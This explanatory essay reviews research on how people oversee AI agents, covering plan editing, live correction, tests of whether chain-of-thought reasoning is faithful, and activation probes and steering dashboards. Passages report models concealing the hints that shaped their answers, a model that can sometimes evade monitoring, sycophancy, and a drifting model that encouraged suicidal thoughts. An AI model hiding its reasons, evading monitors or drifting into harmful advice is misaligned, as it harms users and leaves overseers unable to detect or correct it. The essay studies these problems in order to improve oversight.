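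Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, their edits worsened all three plans that were already correct. The alarm-setting plan's score fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent completed that task correctly less often.

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, which put two transactions into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants could fix the plan by splitting the step. The success rate rose from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, so the task still failed for most people who had the chance to fix the plan.

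Involvement during execution helped more with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could correct its actions, the success rate rose from about 5 to about 22 per cent. Across all six tasks, however, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. People who took part in planning also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and became less confident in the plan.

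He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when they published, and newer agents would make fewer of these mistakes. The tasks also came with fixed instructions, so participants had no preferences of their own to contribute. The results are good evidence that people overlook flaws in a plausible plan, but they do not show that planning together is useless when only the user knows what a good result would be.

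### Benefits of correcting the agent as it works

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could not revise the plan once execution had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for scientific research that removes this restriction. The plan appears in the researcher's project document. The researcher can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, run one step at a time, edit a step's output and run the step again. If a search returns irrelevant papers, for example, the researcher can delete them before the agent summarises the rest.

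Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same agent, using questions from their own projects. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results did not differ significantly. Participants spent 34 per cent of the session passively inspecting output with Cocoa and 54 per cent with chat. With Cocoa, they spent a larger share of the session correcting or adding to the agent's work. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans.

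Seven of the participants also used Cocoa in their own work for a week, and all seven found it especially helpful for finding and synthesising literature. The study is encouraging evidence about how well people can steer an agent, but weaker evidence about oversight, because it did not measure how many of the agent's errors people caught, and better steering did not lead to higher ratings for the results.

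Mozannar and colleagues measured how often Magentic-UI completed tasks correctly when it had access to a simulated user, a second language model with extra information about each task. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 30 to 52 per cent, although Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. In 18 per cent, it had no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. A knowledgeable user can therefore help a lot even if the agent seldom asks. But the simulated user did not have to notice errors in a trace, which people found difficult.

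*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) has the best result for live watching. Its browser extension highlights the part of the page that the agent plans to use next and explains why. The agent acts within five seconds unless the user pauses or rejects the action. The user can then do a few steps by hand and let the agent continue with a record of those steps.

The agent completed 48 per cent of 27 web tasks by itself, and people working alone completed 89 per cent. Together they completed 95 per cent, with the person performing 15 per cent of the steps. People took an average of about ten steps per task when working alone and just over one when working with the agent. The step count doesn't include the effort of watching, which continued even when the person took no steps.

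Those people were three of the researchers who had built the system, so they knew it unusually well and had good reason to pay attention. They usually intervened when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. A short preview gives an attentive user a good chance of stopping mistakes like these. It would probably help less with a guessed aquarium price, which might look normal throughout the five-second preview.

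## Showing the model's written reasoning

A log can show that an agent clicked "Sunday", but the ticket buyer may also want to know why. The usual place to look is the model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use it in later steps.

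Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives a short example of the model finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462, leaving a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, leaving 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the answer is 21, and a reader can check every step. Agents also write reasoning between actions. If the museum agent wrote "Saturday afternoon costs more, so I'll choose Sunday", the buyer could see the mistake and its cause before the click.

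Showing the reasoning helps the buyer only if the text reflects what drives the agent's choice and the buyer notices the faults it reveals. Even if the text is accurate, a supervisor may skim it and miss the crucial line. The text also has to reach the supervisor.

### What the main providers show

Many AI products run on another company's model, and that company decides how much of the model's reasoning the product's developer receives. *Thinking Mode*, a guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the developer receives the chain of thought in a separate field alongside the answer, so the product can display it.

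Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the original text of their models' reasoning. As of late 2026, Anthropic instead offers a summary written by a different model. For its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers receive the summary only if they ask for it. OpenAI also provides summaries only on request, for models including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google does the same for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and can send a series of summaries while the model is still working.

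Anthropic says that summarizing the reasoning prevents misuse, and that omitting the summaries lets the answer start to appear sooner. Another motive is probably to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, a practice called distillation. OpenAI sometimes removes stored reasoning from a conversation to guard against this. Asking a model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may not work, since several of Anthropic's models can refuse.

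Developers then choose what to show. Anthropic is testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates between an agent's actions. In one example, the update reports that a program never refreshes an expired login credential and that the agent is about to edit a file to fix it. Two sentences that explain why the agent is acting and what it will do next may help a supervisor more than several pages of reasoning.

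A summary of the model's reasoning, like a summary of a log, can leave out a revealing detail. A supervisor who sees only the summary can't tell whether that detail was in the original reasoning.

Companies may still check reasoning that users never see. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors full records of its internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including chains of thought. It has added a parallel system to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. The system looks for misaligned behaviour, so the buyer would still have to catch an ordinary mistake such as a wrong date.

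### Testing whether the reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the answer. Readers can't judge this from the text alone, because they don't know what those factors were. The usual test therefore introduces a known factor and checks whether the reasoning reports its influence.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask the question again, but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion or gives only other grounds for choosing C. They calculate:

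faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that changed to match the hint

The calculation leaves out answers that stayed the same, because the hint may not have influenced them.

Yanda Chen and colleagues published the best-known results in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful outputs. When this training made models use hints more, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

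Young ran a similar test on 12 models, most of them newer. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numerical values the model learned in training. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7 per cent overall. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

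The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint stated | Answers that changed to match | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
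| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint involved no added text. Young moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, which changed few answers.

The written reasoning was least likely to acknowledge the two hints that resemble social pressure. So if a patient asks a chatbot for a second opinion and mentions the doctor's diagnosis, the chatbot's reasoning can look like independent support for that diagnosis even when the diagnosis determined the answer.

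The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. In one of Young's methods, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. The other method accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For the expert's opinion, it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 under the first method. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the expert, but often did not present the expert's opinion as a basis for the answer. An alert reader can still ask about a hint that is only mentioned.

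Results from different studies are also hard to compare. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, broader criteria for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher rates of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that reasoning has become more faithful. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge.

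Outside researchers see only summaries of the reasoning of models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't apply the test to it directly. OpenAI can read its own models' original reasoning. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitoring in adversarial tests.

Hiding the reasoning may deprive users of most of the cues it does contain. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a model may leave out the hint simply because final answers are usually short and omit most of its working.

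Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If a researcher changed the remainder of 21 in the divisor example to 24 and the model still answered 21, the written steps would appear to have had little influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the reasoning varied considerably between tasks, so a good result in arithmetic is weak evidence of how much the reasoning influences shopping or medical advice.

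Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help to reveal dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't exactly reflect the model's internal computation. It can also help to reveal ordinary errors. If an agent writes that it will estimate the youth price because it can't find one, the supervisor has good reason to check the total, whatever else influenced the agent. But the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the agent found the real price. The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, are another source of evidence that doesn't rely on what the model writes.

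### Whether readers catch the faults

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested readers with reasoning that contained known faults. They showed each of 800 online workers a single example with a picture, a description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict.

The researchers started with sound reasoning from GPT-4V, a model that can process images, and edited some of it to introduce one of three errors: an omission, a contradiction or an invention. In a hypothetical example, someone takes an umbrella from a stand outside a café, and the picture shows another person's name on the handle. In sound reasoning, the model would note the name, infer that the umbrella belongs to someone else, and conclude that taking it is unacceptable. An omission would be leaving out the name and giving only the verdict.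 A contradiction might be describing the umbrella first as someone else's and then as abandoned. An invention might be adding a waiter who tried to stop the theft.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they were to trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
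|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| With an invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Written reasoning clearly gave people some ability to detect faults. They reported errors over four times as often when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invention as when it was sound. Omissions were much harder to detect. About 61 per cent of the people who were shown one did not report it, and the 15.5 per cent false-alarm rate suggests that some of those who did report an error were guessing or objecting to something else.

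Omissions are harder for readers to catch than contradictions or invented details, such as a waiter who isn't in the picture, because there is no text to question. Readers may also fill in the missing step themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the step too obvious to mention, in which case leaving it out would be a reasonable shortcut. Supervisors have the same difficulty with actions that are missing from an agent's trace.

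Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models. When used as checkers, the six models detected 30 to 68 per cent of the planted omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. In a further test, detection rose to 90 per cent when the researchers asked specifically about omissions, but the checker also raised false alarms on half of the sound examples.

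People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded more confident. Park and colleagues made some examples more hesitant with words such as "perhaps", and others more confident with phrases such as "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of the hesitant examples, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. These figures are well below the average detection rate for the three kinds of error, so they seem to include examples with sound reasoning, and some of the decrease may be a fall in false alarms. But the effect was strongest for omissions, so confident wording probably did make real errors harder to notice. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

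### Agreement and scrutiny

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. The correlation with detection was −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. An obvious explanation is that people check an argument less carefully when they already accept its conclusion. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take the umbrella, for example, may read the verdict and pay little attention to the steps.

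Finding an error could also lower a reader's agreement, since an invented waiter is a reason to doubt the verdict. Participants who detected a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average and their trust in the system at 1.99. Those who missed one averaged 4.08 and 3.12, close to the averages for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues did not assign people to agree or disagree, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that agreement causes people to pay less attention. Both effects may contribute to the link between agreement and missed errors.

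Some people will rely on faulty reasoning because they haven't noticed the fault. Among participants shown reasoning with an omission, 27.5 per cent missed it and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. The figures for contradictions and inventions were 14.5 and 13.0 per cent. Park and colleagues suggest that disagreement between a user and a model could trigger a closer check, but they did not test this. Such a trigger would also miss cases in which the user and the model agree but are both wrong.

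Park and colleagues chose moral scenarios as a worst case. A reader can check a sum with a calculator or a date against a calendar, but many moral judgements have no comparable test. Readers also bring strong intuitions, and a picture can make a weak argument seem more convincing. Readers may therefore be better at detecting errors in programming or arithmetic.

In other respects, the experiment was easier than ordinary use. Participants had only one example to read, and the researchers asked them directly whether it contained an error. A supervisor may have to read the reasoning for dozens of actions without being prompted to look for errors. But the participants had little at stake, and someone spending their own money might read more carefully.

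### Letting people edit the reasoning

Some research systems arrange reasoning as a tree or graph that users can change. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, which shows a tree of reasoning steps. At certain points, the user has to comment or clarify something before the model continues. Users can also add, edit or regenerate steps.

Participants gave Hippo an average rating of 6.44 for helping them make sense of a long chain of reasoning, compared with 5.19 for the ordinary display. They could edit steps in the ordinary display too, but one said, "I don't know where to start." Everyone who used Hippo gave feedback on the reasoning and added or regenerated steps. The pauses and the layout seem to encourage people to use controls they might otherwise ignore.

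*Vis-CoT* (2025) reports similar benefits from a reasoning graph. The graph averaged 88.2 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65.5 for a standard chain of thought. Participants felt more in control and found it easier to spot gaps and circular arguments that dense text tended to hide. They were also more confident in the final answers because they had checked the reasoning and often helped write it. That confidence is helpful if their checks were good, but people can also become too attached to an answer they helped produce.

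Greater control takes effort. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a system for planning tasks, such as designing a fitness programme, that lets users inspect and change a graph of the reasoning. Participants found it more mentally demanding than the comparison system, but gave it a higher median rating for control over how it captured the reasoning (6 versus 4). Several edited the graph only occasionally and used it mainly to check whether the model was still following the right reasoning. One participant adapted the structure of a fitness plan for a study plan.

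These ratings show that a good layout can make people feel more able to steer a model. They are weaker evidence of how many errors people catch, since a person can feel in control and still miss an omission. The trip to Japan in *Plan-Then-Execute* is better evidence of a practical benefit, because the agent succeeded more often when people could correct its actions.

Provider policies limit where developers can use these designs. If a provider returns only a summary of a model's reasoning, a product can't let users edit the original. Anthropic also tells developers to send reasoning back to the model unchanged. A developer can instead ask the model to write a plan as part of its normal output, as Magentic-UI does, and let the user edit that.

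Editing can work even if the explanation was unfaithful, because the user's correction becomes part of the text that the model uses next. But correcting a stated reason may have no effect if that reason never influenced the choice. If the agent's stated reason for choosing Sunday is the price, telling it that money doesn't matter might not change the date. "Choose Saturday even if it costs more" is a safer correction because it specifies the result the buyer wants.

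## Showing a model's internal activations as it runs

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, may contain evidence missing from its written reasoning, but people can't read them directly. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, each layer produces 5,120 of these numbers for every token. Researchers have therefore built displays that turn the numbers into a few named readings, such as "empathetic" or "sycophantic" (inclined to flatter and agree), and show them beside the chat.

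### How a display calculates a reading

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes it and passes it to the next layer. To build a display, a designer chooses a layer and a token, records the list at that point and calculates a score from it.

One method uses a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

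p = sigmoid(x · w)

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), converts the total z into a number between 0 and 1. With only two activations, x = (3, 1), and weights w = (1, −1), the total would be 3 − 1 = 2. The sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88, so the display might show 88 per cent. Training adjusts the weights until examples with the property get high scores and examples without it get low ones.

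Another method uses a trait vector, which is a direction in activation space along which a trait grows or shrinks. To find one for empathy, researchers instruct the model to answer the same questions with compassion and then with detachment. They average the activations for each set of answers and subtract the detached average from the compassionate one. The result is the vector v. The score for a new list of activations, a, is:

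s = (a · v) ÷ |v|²

The denominator, v · v, is the square of the vector's length. With v = (2, 0), it equals 4. If the activations at one turn of the conversation are (3, 1), the score is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If they are (1, 1) at the next turn, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. This drop of 1 equals the gap in score between the average compassionate answer and the average detached one. The second activation doesn't affect the score because v's second entry is zero, so the gauge would miss anything the model represented only in that activation.

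A live display repeats the calculation at every turn. It can do this at the last token of the user's message, before the model starts its reply, so in principle it can warn the supervisor earlier than any display of the model's output.

A reading may still add little to what the supervisor can learn from the text. For example, a probe for harmful requests could simply be responding to the word "bomb". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any such probe with a classifier given only the text, using prompts whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are harmful.

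### How the gauge becomes a control

The same vector can change the model's behaviour. In a technique called steering, software adds a multiple of the vector to the activations as the model runs, and the later layers use the altered numbers. In the example above, adding half of v to (1, 1) gives (2, 1), which raises the score from 0.5 to 1. Adding the whole vector would raise it by 1. A slider could let the user choose the multiple, and negative values would push the model towards the opposite trait.

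Adjusting a model's activations as it runs would let a supervisor direct its behavior in a way that a stop button can't. For example, they could make a chatbot less flattering without ending the conversation or finding the right words to ask for it. Mathematically, the adjustment is guaranteed only to change the flattery score at the point where it is made. Experiments are needed to test whether the replies become less flattering and whether anything else changes too.

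### A dashboard of what a chatbot represents about its user

Researchers had proposed such displays before anyone tested how users would react to them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built and tested a prototype, TalkTuner, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B and shows how the model represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These representations matter because a chatbot may give different people different answers without telling them.

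The researchers needed conversations labelled with the user's characteristics to train the probes. No suitable collection existed, so they had two language models generate 13,900 by role-playing. To read a characteristic, they added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's latest message and recorded the activations at the final token of the added text. To steer the model, they trained separate control probes on activations from the end of the user's message and pushed the model's activations in the direction of those probes' weights.

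They tested steering with 30 questions per attribute, including one about how to style hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model in opposite directions, for example towards an older adult and towards an adolescent, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group.

| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | Steering success with reading probe | Steering success with control probe |
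|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes, with accuracies from 0.91 to 0.96, but better at changing the answers. The direction in a model that best reads an attribute can therefore differ from the one that best changes the answers. The success rates show that steering produced recognisable differences, but they don't measure whether those differences were good for the user. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, for example, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

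In the user study, 19 people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version with the dashboard, and one that also let them change the dashboard's readings and regenerate the answer. The readings of age, gender and education matched what participants said about themselves 78 per cent of the time after six turns, well below the accuracy on synthetic conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Some of the women found the mistakes frustrating.

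A dashboard reading can be wrong about the user but still accurately show how the model represents them. One man kept receiving suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. The reading explained the unsuitable suggestions, and he could correct the setting instead of objecting to each one. Chen and colleagues several times saw the chatbot's behaviour match a mistaken reading.

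Participants also experimented with the controls. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then lowered the socioeconomic setting and received one for eight days. Three found that the answers were more detailed when they set the gender to male. Nearly half of the participants identified some kind of bias. An ordinary chat would seldom reveal this, because each user sees only the answer meant for someone like them. But setting an attribute by hand pushes the model's confidence in it to the maximum, so the differences may be larger than in normal use.

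Participants wanted to see the readings, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average, although five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them and seven raised concerns about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of the readings, and trust often fell when participants found stereotyped answers. Chen and colleagues describe the study as a way to gather reactions and design ideas. The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the study did not measure whether they made better decisions with the dashboard.

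### Predicting a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions

TalkTuner displays a model's representation of the person. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) displayed a forecast of the chatbot's own character. They asked 80 people to create a companion for emotional support by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. An instruction such as "be supportive" may make a chatbot kind, but may also make it agree with harmful ideas.

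The system calculated scores for eight pairs of opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, using a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. About half of the participants saw the scores in a sunburst, a circular chart in which a longer wedge means a stronger trait. The others saw only a list of traits with definitions. Everyone predicted the traits before seeing any scores, then had ten minutes to chat with their companion. They could revise the instructions at any time.

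Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores but were often too high or too low.

Some of this apparent error may have come from the measurements. To test the scores, the researchers had another model write system prompts expressing each trait at five levels, then checked how closely the scores followed the levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores (R²) for five of the trait pairs, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. The scores for "honest" and "factual" come from the sycophancy and hallucination vectors, so the participants' predictions for those traits may have been more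 accurate than the comparison suggests. The researchers also had to convert the ratings to a different scale, which could have made the predictions look too extreme.

The display did not lead people to design their chatbots differently. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the final chatbots scored similarly in both groups. It also did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The people who saw it still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their desire to use it again at 6.05.

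Participants who had seen the display trusted the chatbot more at the end, at 5.60 compared with 5.13. But the rise in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups, so this is weak evidence that the display increased trust. If it did, that would not be clearly good, because the chatbots were no better and one of the safety readings was poor. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since almost any sensible instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot. They also suggest that people may need more practice with the display.

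### A display that updates during the conversation

A forecast made from the instructions can become outdated once the conversation starts. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 246 people, comparing a fixed display with one that changed at every turn.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and built vectors for empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness, using 400 responses for each trait and discarding those that didn't clearly express it. They validated the scores against system prompts written to express each trait at ten levels, and R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. To check the prompts, three people rated a sample of 60, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on the ten-point scale.

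All participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for a second ten-minute chat. The first group again had no display. The second saw a sunburst of the scores based on the system prompt alone. The third saw a sunburst that updated after each message, a line showing how a chosen trait had changed over the conversation, and a cue pointing out the trait that had changed most. Each participant talked to an ordinary assistant in one chat and a bold character willing to play any role in the other, in varying order.

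Participants rated the six traits before each chat, after reading the system prompt, and again afterwards. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the model's scores:

error = √(sum of the six squared differences ÷ 6)

Squaring gives large misses more weight. Someone who was exactly right about five traits but missed the sixth by 1.38 would have an error of about 0.56.

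Without a display, people did poorly, and talking to the chatbot didn't help. In the first session, their average error rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 afterwards with the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.69 with the role-playing chatbot. The error after the chat was measured against the chatbot's average scores.

The table gives the results of the second session as differences in standard deviations (d). A negative value means less error.

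| Participants' rating | Model's score used for comparison | Any display compared with none | Updating display compared with fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | At the start | −0.49 | Both groups saw the same scores |
| After the chat | At the start | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | At the last turn | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | −0.36 | −0.32 |

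The researchers treated the comparison with the average as the main one because participants were judging the whole conversation. If errors are normally distributed, a d of −0.36 means that about 64 per cent of people with a display did better than the average person without one. The display mainly helped people who talked to the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to judge.

The updating display beat the fixed one only on the main measure. One participant's ratings show how an old reading on the fixed display can mislead. The chatbot's scores indicated honesty on most turns, but this person, who said they had used the chart to guide their ratings, rated it mildly sycophantic at the end, almost exactly as they had before the chat. People with the updating display reported consulting it more often. They rated it more innovative than the fixed display, less clear, and about equally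 practical.

The display may also have limited overconfidence. People who didn't see one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher than before on a seven-point scale, although they had little reason to, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. Neither measure clearly rose among people who saw a display. However, these are changes within each group, which are weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the groups.

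### What counts as an error

The experiment measured error against the scores that the display was based on, so people with a display had already seen much of what their answers were marked against. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the entire conversation, which takes more than copying the latest reading. That is a fair defence of the task, but it doesn't show that the scores are a better guide to the chatbot's behaviour than its words are.

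One participant talked to the role-playing chatbot about making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator. They ignored the updating display, saying they could judge the replies by reading them, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. Its empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers count the participant's rating as a very large error, though they acknowledge that the replies sounded supportive. The score may have detected an indifference that the wording concealed, or it may have been wrong. Independent ratings of the replies could have helped decide between these explanations.

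In another conversation, the chatbot's text matched its hidden empathy score. The fixed display showed a mildly empathetic chatbot, but after the user asked about retirement savings, the replies seemed cold and the hidden score fell to −0.65. The user rated the chatbot unempathetic without seeing that score. A large change in a trait is not necessarily a problem, however, since an unemotional answer about savings is unlikely to be dangerous.

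The validation also leaves room for doubt. A chatbot instructed to be sycophantic at level 8 out of 10 is an unusually clear example, similar to those that produced the vector. Sycophancy that develops gradually in a conversation may look different inside the model. In simulated chats with the assistant, messages designed to bring out each trait raised the empathy score by 0.66 but the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic or the gauge barely registered its sycophancy.

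Understanding a chatbot also does not by itself prevent harm. Participants were not trying to stop or correct anything, and the study did not count how many bad answers they refused to act on. In terms of the four probabilities, the display may help reveal a problem and make it easier to recognise, but the experiment provides no evidence about whether people would then act in time or whether their action would work.

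### Readings that predict harmful answers

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring harm. They studied three larger open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). For each model, they averaged the activations across a wide range of roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted that average from the average for the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. A low score on the resulting axis means the model has moved away from its usual role.

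The scores stayed fairly high in simulated conversations about coding and writing but fell in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations resembling therapy. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter model drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A display showing the drift would have been useful there if someone other than the distressed user had been watching it.

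To test the connection more systematically, the researchers gave the models different roles, took a reading on the first turn, and asked a harmful question on the second. The correlation between the readings and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, with more harm further from the assistant. Squaring these figures suggests that the readings accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but a reading far from that end was not a reliable sign of harm. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far away, but the demon was much more likely to do harm.

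### Readings on unfamiliar inputs

A gauge that works on its test examples may fail in the conversations where people need it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model the 246 participants used. They built five probes for each of deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example.

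They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. The table shows the best of the five probes in each test.

| Property | Score on familiar examples | Unfamiliar examples | Score on unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | Identical replies that are honest or deceptive depending on the situation | 0.992 |
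| Deception | 1.000 | Role-plays with different honest and deceptive replies | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations with an assistant | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | False claims about arithmetic instead of general facts | 0.879 |

The probes worked best when the new examples had the same structure as the training data. The deception probes were trained on identical sentences placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. They did well on new examples where the honest and deceptive replies were also identical, but much worse where the replies differed. A supervisor looking at a percentage can't easily tell which case applies.

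Even a fairly good probe can raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 replies are deceptive, and that a warning light comes on for 80 per cent of deceptive replies and 20 per cent of honest ones. It would come on for 8 deceptive replies and 198 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the warnings would be correct, and people would probably soon learn to ignore the light.

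*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. The probes were worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones when they had been trained on other datasets, and could barely do so when they had been trained on a different kind of task. But new probes trained on the unfamiliar data could still do well, which suggests that the information was still in the activations, in a form the old probes couldn't detect.

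Better methods may solve part of the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe activations by comparing them with reference examples. This raised the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when probes moved from one set of mathematics problems to another on the same model, but it made almost no difference on a test of detecting unsafe content. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results on a narrower task, detecting when a model has confused which details in a text belong together. Across six models, a probe that received no further training still identified errors better than the model's own confidence did when one aspect of the text changed, such as the vocabulary. When two aspects changed at once, the probe kept its advantage on five of the six.

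Larger models may also be easier to read. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 0.964 on the same deception role-plays where their best probe scored 0.706. The models behind today's leading products are much more capable than the ones in the user studies, so poor readings from small models don't show how well a display would work in those products. Readings from a more capable model could also be worse, because it may behave in ways that no one thought to include in the probe's training examples.

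### Traits that the display leaves out

A display can warn users only about properties that someone has built a way to measure. The six traits in the 246-person study suit a companion chatbot, but showing them would not help the ticket buyer whose polite, honest agent is choosing the wrong day. A probe for whether an answer is correct would be more relevant, but such probes transfer poorly between tasks.

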